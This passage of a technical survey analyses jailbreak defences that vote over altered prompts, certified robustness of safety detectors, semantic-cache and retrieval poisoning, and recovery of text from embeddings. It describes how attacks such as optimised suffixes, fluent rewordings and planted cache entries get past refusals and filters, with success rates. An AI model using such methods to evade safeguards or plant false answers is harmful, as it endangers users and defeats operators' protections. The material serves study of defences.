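The combined method's image radius of 3.76 is for one added token, so the method does not certify an image change of that length together with 3.07 added tokens. With three added tokens and an image change of length 0.5, it certified 38% of the memes. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost none, even when the image hardly changed.

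The radius for changes anywhere in the text is small because the decision often depends on one or two words. For example, changing "love" to "hate" in the meme caption "Look how many people love you" can reverse the detector's decision. Random noise can change these words just as an attacker can. Randomly replacing a quarter of the tokens reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% when applied to the whole text, but only to 95% when applied just to the end. Hiding half of the words and image patches reduced the average share of "unsafe" votes from 100% to 12%.

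Even these modest radii depend on a very cautious rule. The filter flags an input if more than 0.0046% (about one in 22,000) of its noisy copies look unsafe.

The calculations are also slow. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a data-centre processor, although a faster version with smaller radii took 44 seconds. AdaptDel+, which uses a much smaller classifier, took about two seconds per text.

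### Rewordings and reversals

Counting word edits measures changes in meaning no better than counting character edits. Changing "Lock the door" to "Make sure the door is locked" takes four word edits, while changing it to "Unlock the door" takes one, so any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the opposite instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, calling edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

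Better classifiers or more votes would not extend these certificates to full rewordings. If an attacker replaces every word, the only votes certain to stay the same are those based on no words. The bound needs more than half of the votes to be unaffected, so most of them would have to be based on an empty text. A jailbreak that retells a request as a story or disguises it as a coding task is therefore outside any useful radius. Certificates based on synonym lists can cover a text in which every word has changed, but only if it keeps the original sentence structure and every replacement comes from the lists.

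Reversals cause the opposite problem, because the certificate covers texts that should get a different label. Chen and colleagues note that a 20-token suffix is enough to make a harmful request harmless, for example by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector certified against suffixes of that length would have to flag the harmless version too. As with verified regions in embedding space, such mistakes are tolerable if the certified label is "unsafe" but dangerous if it is "safe".

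## Do defences that average over altered copies of a prompt work?

Proofs of robustness to a set number of edits cover only a few changed words. Several defences against jailbreaks use the majority vote from randomised smoothing but offer a weaker guarantee or none. They make altered copies of a prompt, run the model on each, and follow the majority of the responses. This stops most attacks that rely on an optimised nonsense string. It protects much less against fluent prompts, and in some tests on recent models it raised the attack success rate.

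The defences all assume that an engineered attack string stops working when a few characters change, while the request next to it keeps its meaning. Most altered copies would then amount to a plain harmful request with some noise, which the model refuses. The defences therefore need the model's output to stay stable under small changes to the plain request, but not under small changes to the attack string.

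### What a vote does

Let p be the probability that the model refuses a randomly altered copy of a prompt. If the defence makes ten copies and refuses when at least six of them are refused, the probability of a refusal is

Σ C(10, t) · p^t · (1 − p)^(10 − t), summed over t from 6 to 10

| Chance of refusing one copy | Chance that the vote refuses |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
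| 0.8 | 0.97 |

Voting therefore amplifies the model's most common response to altered copies of the prompt. If the model refuses most copies, the vote makes refusal nearly certain, and if it answers most copies, the vote removes most of the remaining refusals. Adding copies strengthens both effects but doesn't change p, which only the alterations can do.

### Changing characters

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these defences. It makes copies of the prompt, replaces or inserts random characters throughout each one, collects a response to each copy, and uses a judge to label each response harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, it returns a harmful response. Otherwise it returns a harmless one. A tie therefore counts as a refusal, which raises the 0.05 in the table to 0.15 and the 0.97 to 0.99.

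The original results are dated because they concern models such as Vicuna and Llama-2. GCG, which adds nonsense suffixes to requests, succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama-2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used random replacements and more than six copies. Even two copies reduced them to about 14% and 3%. Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes against a differentiable imitation of the defence, and these worked no better than ordinary ones.

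SmoothLLM was less consistent against PAIR's natural-language rewrites. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The alterations also damage ordinary prompts. When 5% of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Guessing between the two options in each question would give 50%, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Stronger alterations sometimes made Vicuna and Llama-2 reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, a response that some judges wrongly count as a successful jailbreak.

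Robey and colleagues report a variant that avoids the loss on an instruction-following test. It counts a prompt as an attack only if every copy produces a harmful response, and otherwise returns the model's response to the unaltered prompt. Taken literally, this would let a jailbreak that fails on even one copy get its original harmful answer, so the description probably leaves out a step.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

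SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops an attack. The formula assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. If α is the probability that a random copy meets this condition, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

The average attack on Llama-2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If changing 8 suffix characters is enough to break the attack (k = 8), each altered copy has about a 0.78 chance of breaking it (α), and a vote of ten copies stops the attack 99% of the time. If it takes 12, α falls to about 0.09, and the vote stops the attack about 0.1% of the time.

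The guarantee therefore depends on having the right value of k, which varies with the attack. Unlike an edit-count proof, SmoothLLM's formula holds only for attacks that meet its assumptions, and it does not apply to prompts without a separate suffix.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna. Attack success did not drop to zero after a certain number of changes but declined gradually. For GCG on Llama-2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve

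attack success after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The last term means that, according to the fit, about 1.3% of attacks succeed however many characters change.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. In their example, with a 240-character prompt and a 100-character suffix, α is then at least about 0.93, and the formula gives a ten-copy vote a success probability above 99.9%.

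This figure is probably too high, because the formula applies to a single suffix while the curve is an average over many. If every suffix had a 5% chance of surviving each alteration, voting would stop nearly all of them. But if one suffix in 20 always survived and the rest never did, the average would also be 5%, and voting would stop only 95% of attacks. The fitted curve doesn't show which case applies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters and assumed that attackers do not adapt to the defence.

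### Paraphrases and summaries

Semantic smoothing rewrites each copy of a prompt in a way meant to preserve its meaning, instead of changing random characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The model does the rewriting itself. A small trained network, the policy, chooses suitable rewrites for each prompt, and the responses then go to a vote.

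These results are also dated. The table shows the results for Vicuna-13B, with 50 harmful requests per attack. An adaptive attack runs directly against the defended model, while the prepared prompts came from attacks on the undefended model. AutoDAN automatically refines handwritten jailbreaks.

| Defence | PAIR, prepared prompts | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
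| None | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, random replacements | 46% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Summaries only | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Randomly chosen rewrites | 44% | 58% | 68% | 30.7% |
| Rewrites chosen by the policy | 20% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

Semantic smoothing with the policy was safer and more useful than SmoothLLM. Much of the advantage came from how the policy chose rewrites, since random rewrites did worse than SmoothLLM against both adaptive attacks. The policy learned to summarise or reformat suspicious prompts and to make only small corrections to ordinary ones. Its training data included other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the same instruction-following test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new attacks. But the policy also did well against AutoDAN, which it was not trained on.

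Summaries probably help because they can remove a fictional story and leave the plain request. This differs from the mechanism in the premise because the summary removes part of the prompt's meaning instead of breaking a brittle string. It works only if the summary drops the story, and in one of Ji and colleagues' own examples, the summary of a PAIR prompt kept both the fictional setting and the demand for a compliant opening.

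They also found that GCG's suffixes have more meaning than they appear to. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it turned 83 of the suffixes into recognisable instructions, such as to write the answer as a poem or as test code, and dropped the other 17. In a separate test, people saw a response and two paraphrased prompts, and picked the prompt that had produced the response 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some suffixes therefore seem to work as garbled instructions, which a paraphrase can restore rather than remove.

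### Noise on the embeddings

In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) altered the prompt's embeddings instead of its text. Their defence, RESTA, makes ten copies of the prompt's token embeddings and adds noise to the part that comes from the user. The model predicts the next token of the response from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to all of them. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the response from the original embeddings. This needs no judge and takes less computation than generating ten full responses, but it only works if a response that starts as a refusal continues as one.

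The table compares the defences on Vicuna-13B. All the attack prompts were prepared in advance against the undefended model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, and IFEval measures how often the model follows exact instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
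| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA preserved general answer quality much better than SmoothLLM, but at this noise level it harmed exact instruction-following almost as much. With σ = 0.4, the IFEval score fell only to 44.4%, but PAIR still succeeded half the time. The type of noise matters as well as the voting method. When Hase and colleagues kept the token vote but changed characters instead of embeddings, GCG succeeded 44% of the time.

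The noise in the table acts only along each token's own vector. Hase and colleagues expected this to preserve meaning, because it changes the vector's length but not its direction. However, the vector reverses if the noise is negative and larger than the vector's length. If a token vector had length 1, noise with σ = 1 would reverse it 16% of the time.

Ordinary Gaussian noise stopped GCG with a σ between 0.01 and 0.04, about 30 times smaller than the values needed for noise along the vector. Ordinary noise is still the larger perturbation, because it is added to each of the 5,120 coordinates in Vicuna-13B's token vectors. At those settings it has a length of about 0.7 to 2.9, while noise along the vector typically has a length of about 0.2 to 1.2.

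Voting on tokens can also split the refusals between different opening words. If three of ten copies would start with "I", three with "Sorry" and four with "Sure", then "Sure" wins even though six copies were about to refuse. Random changes to hidden states can also weaken refusal, so noise does not always push a model towards refusing.

### Related questions in ordinary language

Defences that average over altered copies of a prompt assume that the alterations disrupt the attack more easily than the request. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested prompts for which this may not be true. They started with 100 harmful questions and had a model without safety training answer each one in many ways. GPT-4o then wrote questions that would lead to those answers, about 1,000 per original question. They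 did not ask either model for a jailbreak or optimise the prompts against the target model.

GPT-4o refused all the original questions when asked once, and answered only 3% of them when asked 100 times. But for 89% of the questions, it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the 1,000 related prompts. With simple paraphrases, it did so for 67%.

On average, only 36 in 1,000 of the related prompts worked, so a vote over random prompts from this wider neighbourhood would almost always result in refusal. But the defence makes altered copies of the attacker's prompt, not of the original question, and an attacker can choose one of the 36.

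On GPT-3.5, the team compared their prompts with engineered attacks under several defences.

| Attack | No defence | Non-dictionary words removed | Synonyms substituted | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 93% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| Related natural prompts | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

The comparison exaggerates how stable the individual natural prompts are. A question counted as broken if any of its roughly 1,000 prompts worked, while the published collections for the other attacks contain at most one prompt per request. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 without a defence, about 123 natural prompts per question worked. If each of those had an independent 1.4% chance of working against SmoothLLM, about 82% of the questions would still count as broken. The result shows that an attacker with many natural prompts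 can get past the defence, but not that most of those prompts would work against it.

Addepalli and colleagues also used a sentence-embedding model to measure how close each prompt was to the original question. On GPT-3.5, the attack still succeeded for close to 80% of the questions when they counted only prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Prompts fairly close to a refused question in embedding space can therefore still get harmful answers.

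### When rewording reverses a refusal

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) wrote 25 variants of each of 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. The requests were for things such as ransomware notes and malware. Some variants gave the model a role, and others made the request hypothetical or changed its level of detail.

GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Even so, GPT-4o complied at least partially with at least one variant of 27.7% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. The failures were concentrated in certain requests. If they had been spread evenly, these figures would have been about 67% and 74%. Variants asking for the text of a ransomware note succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while those asking for malware code never succeeded.

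These figures overstate how often rewording alone reverses a refusal. Some variants asked for a high-level description or added safety limits, so the model may have been right to answer them.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, controlled the meaning more carefully. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, with the aim implied (indirect), stated plainly (direct) or stated bluntly. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, answered 52.6% of the indirect requests, 11.0% of the direct ones and 1.9% of the blunt ones.

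A request counted as answered if at least one of eight responses complied, so the rates for a single response would be lower. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version. Of these, 297 still got at least one answer that two automated graders both rated harmful as a response to the original request.

*Mood Matters* (2026) reports that models refused harmful and harmless requests alike most often when they were phrased as commands or statements. This suggests that a model's decision depends partly on grammatical form, although the paper also reports that a sense of harmfulness can sustain refusal without the grammatical cue.

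However, refusal depends on more than alarming words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), removing such words from harmful prompts left a Qwen model's refusal rate at 100% and reduced that of SmolLM2, a weaker model, from 66% to 59%. Leaving a prompt's aim unstated may do more to prevent refusal than avoiding particular words.

For a defence that rewrites prompts, it therefore matters how directly the rewrite states the request. A faithful paraphrase of an indirect request is usually also indirect, so the model may answer most of the copies. Stating the aim bluntly might make the model refuse again, but if the rewriter guesses the aim wrongly, the model would also refuse harmless requests.

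### Tests on newer models

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested these defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, OLMo 3.1 and DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 without a defence, so the defences could improve results only on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The last defence in the table hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote.

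| Attack success rate | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Hide, refill and vote | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

None of the three defences helped both models. Hiding parts of the prompt and having a model fill them in halved the attack success rate on Granite 4.1 but seems to have raised it on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a model filling gaps in a role-play prompt tends to reconstruct the role-play.

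The study attributes SmoothLLM's increase on Phi-4 to character noise that weakens refusal near the boundary between refusing and answering. Voting alone could also contribute. If a model answers a prompt 70% of the time, a majority vote over ten copies produces an answer 85% of the time, even if the alterations have no effect. The increase may also be partly chance, since its p-value was about 0.03 and the study compared 30 pairs of models and defences.

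The votes under semantic smoothing are more informative than the averages because they show that the rewritten copies of each prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken. Extra copies can't help when they all agree. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this agreement, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a fluent jailbreak also preserves the jailbreak.

*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found the same limit with models that read images as well as text. Semantic smoothing was tested against a combination of attacks that encode the harmful request. The attack success rate was 81% with five summaries and 83% with ten, a difference well within chance. The defended model also refused 24% of harmless requests. Encoded requests don't look like ordinary language, so an unusual prompt doesn't necessarily stop working when it is altered.

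Researchers are still developing the approach. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) disrupts each copy at random and repairs it before the vote. The repair could reduce the damage to ordinary prompts, but if it restores a fluent jailbreak, the model would still receive the same request.

### Which attacks are brittle?

The premise fits optimised strings such as GCG's, which depend on exact characters or tokens. These strings are also the easiest attacks to detect by other means. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, needs no altered copies. In Hase and colleagues' tests, such a filter caught every GCG prompt while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It did poorly on PAIR and detected none of the fluent jailbreaks in Pratap and colleagues' study.

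Attackers can also avoid using strings that stop working when slightly altered. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* presents a method that searches for coherent prompts, and reports an average success rate of 89% across 18 models.

The premise does not hold for a fluent prompt if the model also answers most of its close variants. The altered copies contain the same disguised request, so the vote makes a harmful answer more likely. Alterations can still help if they remove the disguise, as summaries sometimes do, or if the model already refuses most of the variants. Before relying on a vote, a developer can measure how often the model refuses single altered copies of jailbreaks that work. If it refuses fewer than half, adding more copies will make the defence worse.

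## What risks come from storing and matching text by its embedding?

Many systems store and compare embeddings to reuse old answers, find relevant documents or avoid keeping the original text. An attacker can exploit these comparisons to send other users a false answer or a planted document. Anyone who obtains the stored embeddings can often reconstruct short texts from them.

### How a semantic cache works

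A semantic cache reuses a language model's answers so the model runs less often. Each entry holds a question, the question's embedding (the key) and the model's answer. The cache embeds each new question and finds the closest key. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is at least a threshold τ, the cache returns the stored answer. This is called a hit. Otherwise the model answers the question, and the cache stores a new entry.

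GPTCache, an open-source cache, has a default similarity threshold of 0.7, and some developers recommend 0.8. For vectors of length 1, these correspond to distances of 0.77 and 0.63. Users often share a cache, so one person's question can determine the answer someone else gets.

Wrong hits are common even without an attacker. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 15.8% of the hits in one collection of chat prompts were valid at a similarity threshold of 0.9.

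### Cache keys as fuzzy hashes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, compare cache keys to hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, and a collision occurs when two different inputs get the same code. Cryptographic hash functions make collisions hard to find through the avalanche effect, where a small change to the input produces a very different output. In a strict version of this effect, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with 50% probability. An attacker therefore can't approach a chosen code by making small changes to the input.

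A semantic cache must give similar questions similar keys, a property that Zhang, Liu and colleagues call locality. They describe the keys as fuzzy hashes and conclude that locality and collision resistance inherently conflict.

They support this with a lower bound on wrong hits. Let h be the probability that a new question matches a given entry, and g the probability that the entry's answer is right for a new question. Then

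share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − g/h

If an answer is right for a fraction g of all questions and its entry matches a fraction h, correct hits make up at most g of all questions, and so at most g/h of the hits. For example, if an answer is right for 1% of questions but its entry matches 2%, at least half of the hits are wrong.

The bound is valid, but it doesn't depend on embeddings and would also hold for a cache that matched questions by their first letter. It shows only that an entry gives wrong answers if it matches more questions than it can answer. If h is no larger than g, the bound allows a cache with no wrong hits. For a malicious answer, g is zero, so every hit is wrong, but the bound doesn't show that an attacker can get any hits.

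In experiments, an attacker writes a malicious prompt and adds a string, found by automated search, that moves the prompt's embedding close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The service caches the model's answer to the malicious prompt and returns it to the next person who asks that question. The attacker doesn't need to edit the cache or know which embedding model it uses.

The table shows how often a question retrieved the planted answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 50 ordinary questions and set GPTCache's threshold to 0.8.

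| Cache | Simple genetic search | Attack tested directly on the cache | Attack tested first on a public embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 36.2% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 12.4% | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure API Management | 15.2% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

These rates are for the exact questions the attacker had prepared for, so they would probably be lower if users worded the questions differently. When the team optimised strings on one embedding model and tested them on another, between 50% and 87% still worked.

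The consequences can be worse when the cache serves an agent, because a stored answer may include an action. In a case study, a user asked a trading agent about market news, and a planted entry made the agent place an order to sell 5,000 shares.

### Does reusing answers require collisions?

A cryptographic hash function has to separate all different inputs, but a cache only has to separate questions that need different answers. Locality requires paraphrases to match, but it doesn't require a malicious prompt to match an unrelated question, which is what the attack depends on.

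An encoder with both paraphrase closeness and neighbour agreement could allow the first kind of match and prevent the second. Suppose questions with the same answer are at most a apart in meaning, and questions with different answers are at least b apart. Paraphrase closeness places the first group within L·a of each other, and neighbour agreement keeps the second group at least b/K apart. A distance threshold t then makes no mistakes if

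L·a ≤ t < b/K

In the earlier example of three sentences about a door, a was 0.1, b was 1, L was 1 and K was 1.2. Any threshold from 0.1 to about 0.83 would match the two paraphrases and exclude "Unlock the door".

Lack of space doesn't rule out such an encoder either. Even with 384 numbers per vector, as in the small model MiniLM, at least 10⁸⁵ vectors of length 1 can fit with a cosine similarity below 0.8 between every pair. Locality therefore doesn't make the conflict inevitable. The attack succeeds because neighbour agreement fails or because the threshold is too loose for the encoder.

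Zhang, Yao and colleagues provide evidence of both problems. They raised the cosine threshold until the cache rejected about 5% of valid hits. This blocked 95.5% of planted entries that combined an unrelated instruction with an optimised string, so the usual threshold was much too loose to stop that attack. An attacker who knew about the stricter threshold might do better by spending longer optimising the string.

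The same change blocked only 24% of the entries from one fluent attack and 37% from another. Both attacks repeat or reword the target question and add text that leads the model to a wrong answer. The added text changes the answer but hardly moves the embedding, so neighbour agreement fails even at short distances.

### Could a real encoder avoid the problem?

A real encoder would have trouble meeting the condition on t, because two questions that differ only in a number may need different answers, and two long, very different questions may need the same one. Tramèr and colleagues' proof about distances applies here if we treat each answer as a label. A distance that always placed questions with the same answer closer together than questions with different answers would be as hard to construct as a system that answers the questions. A perfect encoder would therefore have to do much of the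 computation that the cache is supposed to save.

The condition would also have to hold for every string an attacker could write. Contrastive training penalises mistakes only among the texts in its batches, but an attacker can search for strings unlike any of them.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues add an argument from information theory. An embedding is computed from the text, so it can't contain more information than the text about whether a stored answer is valid. If it contains less, no rule that uses only the embeddings can recover the missing information.

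The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much information real embeddings lose. The team trained a classifier to judge hits from the two question embeddings, and it blocked 61.5% of the hits from one of the fluent attacks, compared with 24% for the stricter cosine threshold at the same nominal false alarm rate. So cosine similarity ignores a lot of useful information in the vectors. The remaining failures could be due to information lost in the embeddings or to the classifier. Attackers can sometimes recover a short text exactly from its embedding, which suggests that for such texts the comparison method is a bigger problem than lost information.

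Their own defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest is closer to the new question than the whole was. Deleting words from an ordinary paraphrase usually lowers the similarity, while deleting an attacker's addition raises it. Deleting a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also raise it, so the defence also checks for signs that the deleted words influenced the stored answer.

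The defence blocked between 82% and 98% of planted entries across three attacks. It reduced their overall success rates from 30.0% to 0.6%, from 80.2% to 2.6%, and from 91.6% to 1.4%. The strongest attack designed to evade it succeeded 8.7% of the time.

A separate cache for each user would stop attackers from reaching anyone else. But it would also produce fewer hits, because users could no longer get answers cached from each other's questions.

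### Comparing the openings of the answers

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, the model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache embeds this opening, compares it with the opening of the stored answer, and returns the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. The attacker can write any prompt but has less control over the answer, which has to contain the malicious content.

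Liang and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. Let y be the correct answer, y* the planted one, and yₖ and y*ₖ their first k tokens. The distance D is one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and m is the length of the shorter answer in tokens. The assumptions are

D(y, y*) > δ/C

D(yₖ, y*ₖ) > ε^(m − k) · D(y, y*)

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The first assumption, semantic separability, is that the planted answer is far from the correct one. The second, prefix coherency, is that the openings keep enough of that distance. The theorem states that if k > m − ⌊log_ε C⌋, the check detects any collision attack with a probability of at least 1 − p. Here p is the maximum probability that the cache treats two texts more than δ apart as a match, which was zero in the team's measurements.

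The proof combines the two inequalities to show that the openings are more than δ apart, so the check rejects the stored answer. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The required length k is very sensitive to ε. With C = 0.5 and answers of 50 tokens, k rises from 17 tokens when ε is 0.98 to 45 when ε is 0.9.

In tests, the openings kept between 93% and 101% of the distance on average, counting only pairs in which both answers had more than 20 tokens. In over half of all pairs, at least one answer was shorter, so its opening was the whole answer.

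The table shows the share of successfully planted answers that a matching question would retrieve, with Qwen3 as the language model and BGE as the embedding model.

| Attack | Without the answer check | With the answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt with an optimised string | 80% | 0% |
| Target question plus an instruction to ignore it | 95% | 1% |
| Target question plus false background information | 97% | 14% |

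With the check, the cache still reused answers for 93% of paraphrased questions, compared with 100% without it. The check took about 69 milliseconds, and the team estimates that the cache keeps 73–97% of its computing savings.

An attacker can get around the check by asking for the correct answer followed by malicious content. The best version of this attack succeeded in 17% of attempts. Liang and colleagues argue that such answers are implausible because the malicious part often contradicts the correct part. But an advertisement, a harmful link or an instruction to an agent doesn't have to contradict the correct part.

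### Answers that are wrong in one detail

The first assumption excludes false answers that closely resemble the correct one. Liang and colleagues give two examples of such answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "Water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level". The openings of these answers have cosine similarities of 0.824 and 0.827 with the openings of the correct answers. In this set-up, the cache accepts any similarity of 0.70 or higher, so it would return both false answers.

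The false answers were less similar to the correct openings than the valid answers to paraphrased questions, which had similarities of 0.969 and 0.952. A threshold of 0.90 would separate these examples but also reject many valid answers, because valid pairs averaged 0.870 and a tenth of them were at 0.734 or below.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover subtle misinformation, but they consider it harder to plant and of limited value to an attacker. Its value depends on which detail is changed, since changing a single word, such as a dose or account number, can do a lot of harm.

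When Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested LaCache against planted wrong answers to factual questions, it blocked all the entries with optimised strings but only 39% and 37% of those from the two fluent attacks. Checking the answers therefore catches large changes of content, but it still relies on neighbour agreement, between answers instead of questions.

### Documents that sit near many questions

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system embeds the user's question, searches a collection for the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to a language model's prompt. If the collection includes public sources such as wikis or forums, an attacker may be able to add a passage to it.

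According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), such an attack requires the system to retrieve the planted passage and the passage to steer the model's answer. The model may ignore a passage even after the system retrieves it. A semantic cache lacks this safeguard because it returns the stored answer directly. But to be retrieved, a planted passage only has to rank above enough of the other passages, not reach a fixed similarity threshold.

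Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attacked nine embedding models by adding an optimised string to a chosen message. When the attacker knew the exact question, the planted passage consistently ranked first. When the attacker knew only the subject, such as Harry Potter, planted passages appeared among the top results for most questions on that subject, even though they made up at most one in every million passages. In one test, a single passage appeared in the top ten for over 65% of questions that the attacker had not seen. Attackers could also target questions on every subject at once, but this took many more passages.

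Geometry helps to explain these results. The attack looks for a passage p that is similar on average to a set of sample questions q₁, …, qₙ. The average dot product with the questions equals the dot product with their average:

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · p) = ((1/n) Σ qᵢ) · p

The best position is therefore in the direction of the average question embedding. Suppose there are many questions, with embeddings of length 1 and a cosine of c between every pair. Their average has a length of about √c and a cosine of about √c with each question. If c is 0.5, as it might be for questions on one subject, a passage in this direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with every question, so it is closer to each question than the questions are to each other. If c is 0.1, as it might be for unrelated questions, the passage's cosine with each question is only about 0.32, and genuine passages can outrank it more easily.

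Placing paraphrases close together thus helps the attacker, because related questions cluster around a single point. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that models whose embeddings point in similar directions tend to be more vulnerable, which fits the calculation. Models that rank by dot product were more vulnerable than those that rank by cosine, probably because lengthening a vector can raise its dot product with many questions at once.

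More recent papers still describe this threat. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a 2025 attack that steers a system's answers with a single document. The paper's own defence limits which parts of the prompt the model can combine. Other defences act on the retrieved passages before the model reads them. *ProGRank* (2026) reorders the passages to push planted ones down the list, and *GuardRAG* (2026) filters them without extra training or model calls. *ShieldRAG* tests its defence against several attacks at once, since a real collection could contain more than one kind of planted document.

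Defences that work against fixed attacks may fail when attackers adapt to them. *ProGRank* notes that adaptive attacks can weaken many existing defences, and Ben-Tov and Sharif got past common defences by adapting their own attack.

Some defences come with a proven guarantee. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a method that generates a separate answer from each retrieved document and combines the answers. If eight of ten documents lead to the correct answer and the other two are planted, a majority vote still gives the correct answer. The guarantee depends on the number of planted documents rather than on distances between vectors, so it avoids the embedding gap. But it fails if most of the top ten documents are planted, and the method doesn't suit questions that require facts from several documents.

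### Recovering a text from its embedding

Some organisations send only embeddings to an outside database because they believe this keeps the text private. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker who can query the same embedding model can often recover the text from its embedding, which is called embedding inversion.

Their method, Vec2Text, trains one model to guess a text from its embedding. It then embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between that embedding and the target to revise the guess. The process repeats. The next table shows the results for 32-token passages from Wikipedia. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

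| Rounds of revision | BLEU | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 | 0% |
| 1 | 50.7 | 0% |
| 20 | 83.9 | 40.2% |
| 50 | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| 50, with several candidate texts per round | 97.3 | 92.0% |

An attacker trying to guess the text behind a stored embedding can tell when the guesses are improving, because an almost correct text usually has a nearby vector. A cryptographic hash doesn't give this feedback, since a guess that is wrong by one letter looks as bad as any other wrong guess. Any encoder with paraphrase closeness does. Neighbour agreement, which would protect a cache, makes the feedback more reliable because a close vector then guarantees a close meaning. An encoder that gave all paraphrases the same vector would hide the exact wording but still reveal what the text was about.

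Morris and colleagues also tested clinical notes with invented names. They recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes exactly. Longer texts are harder to recover, and the team recovered only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens from an older OpenAI model's embeddings.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, recovering 94% of the 32-token passages. They also found that the attack works best on texts of the length it was trained on. With the older OpenAI model, the attack recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, although passwords have little meaning for an embedding to represent.

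Newer commercial models are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked three embedding models using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the start or end.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |
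| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 24.5% | 47.4% |

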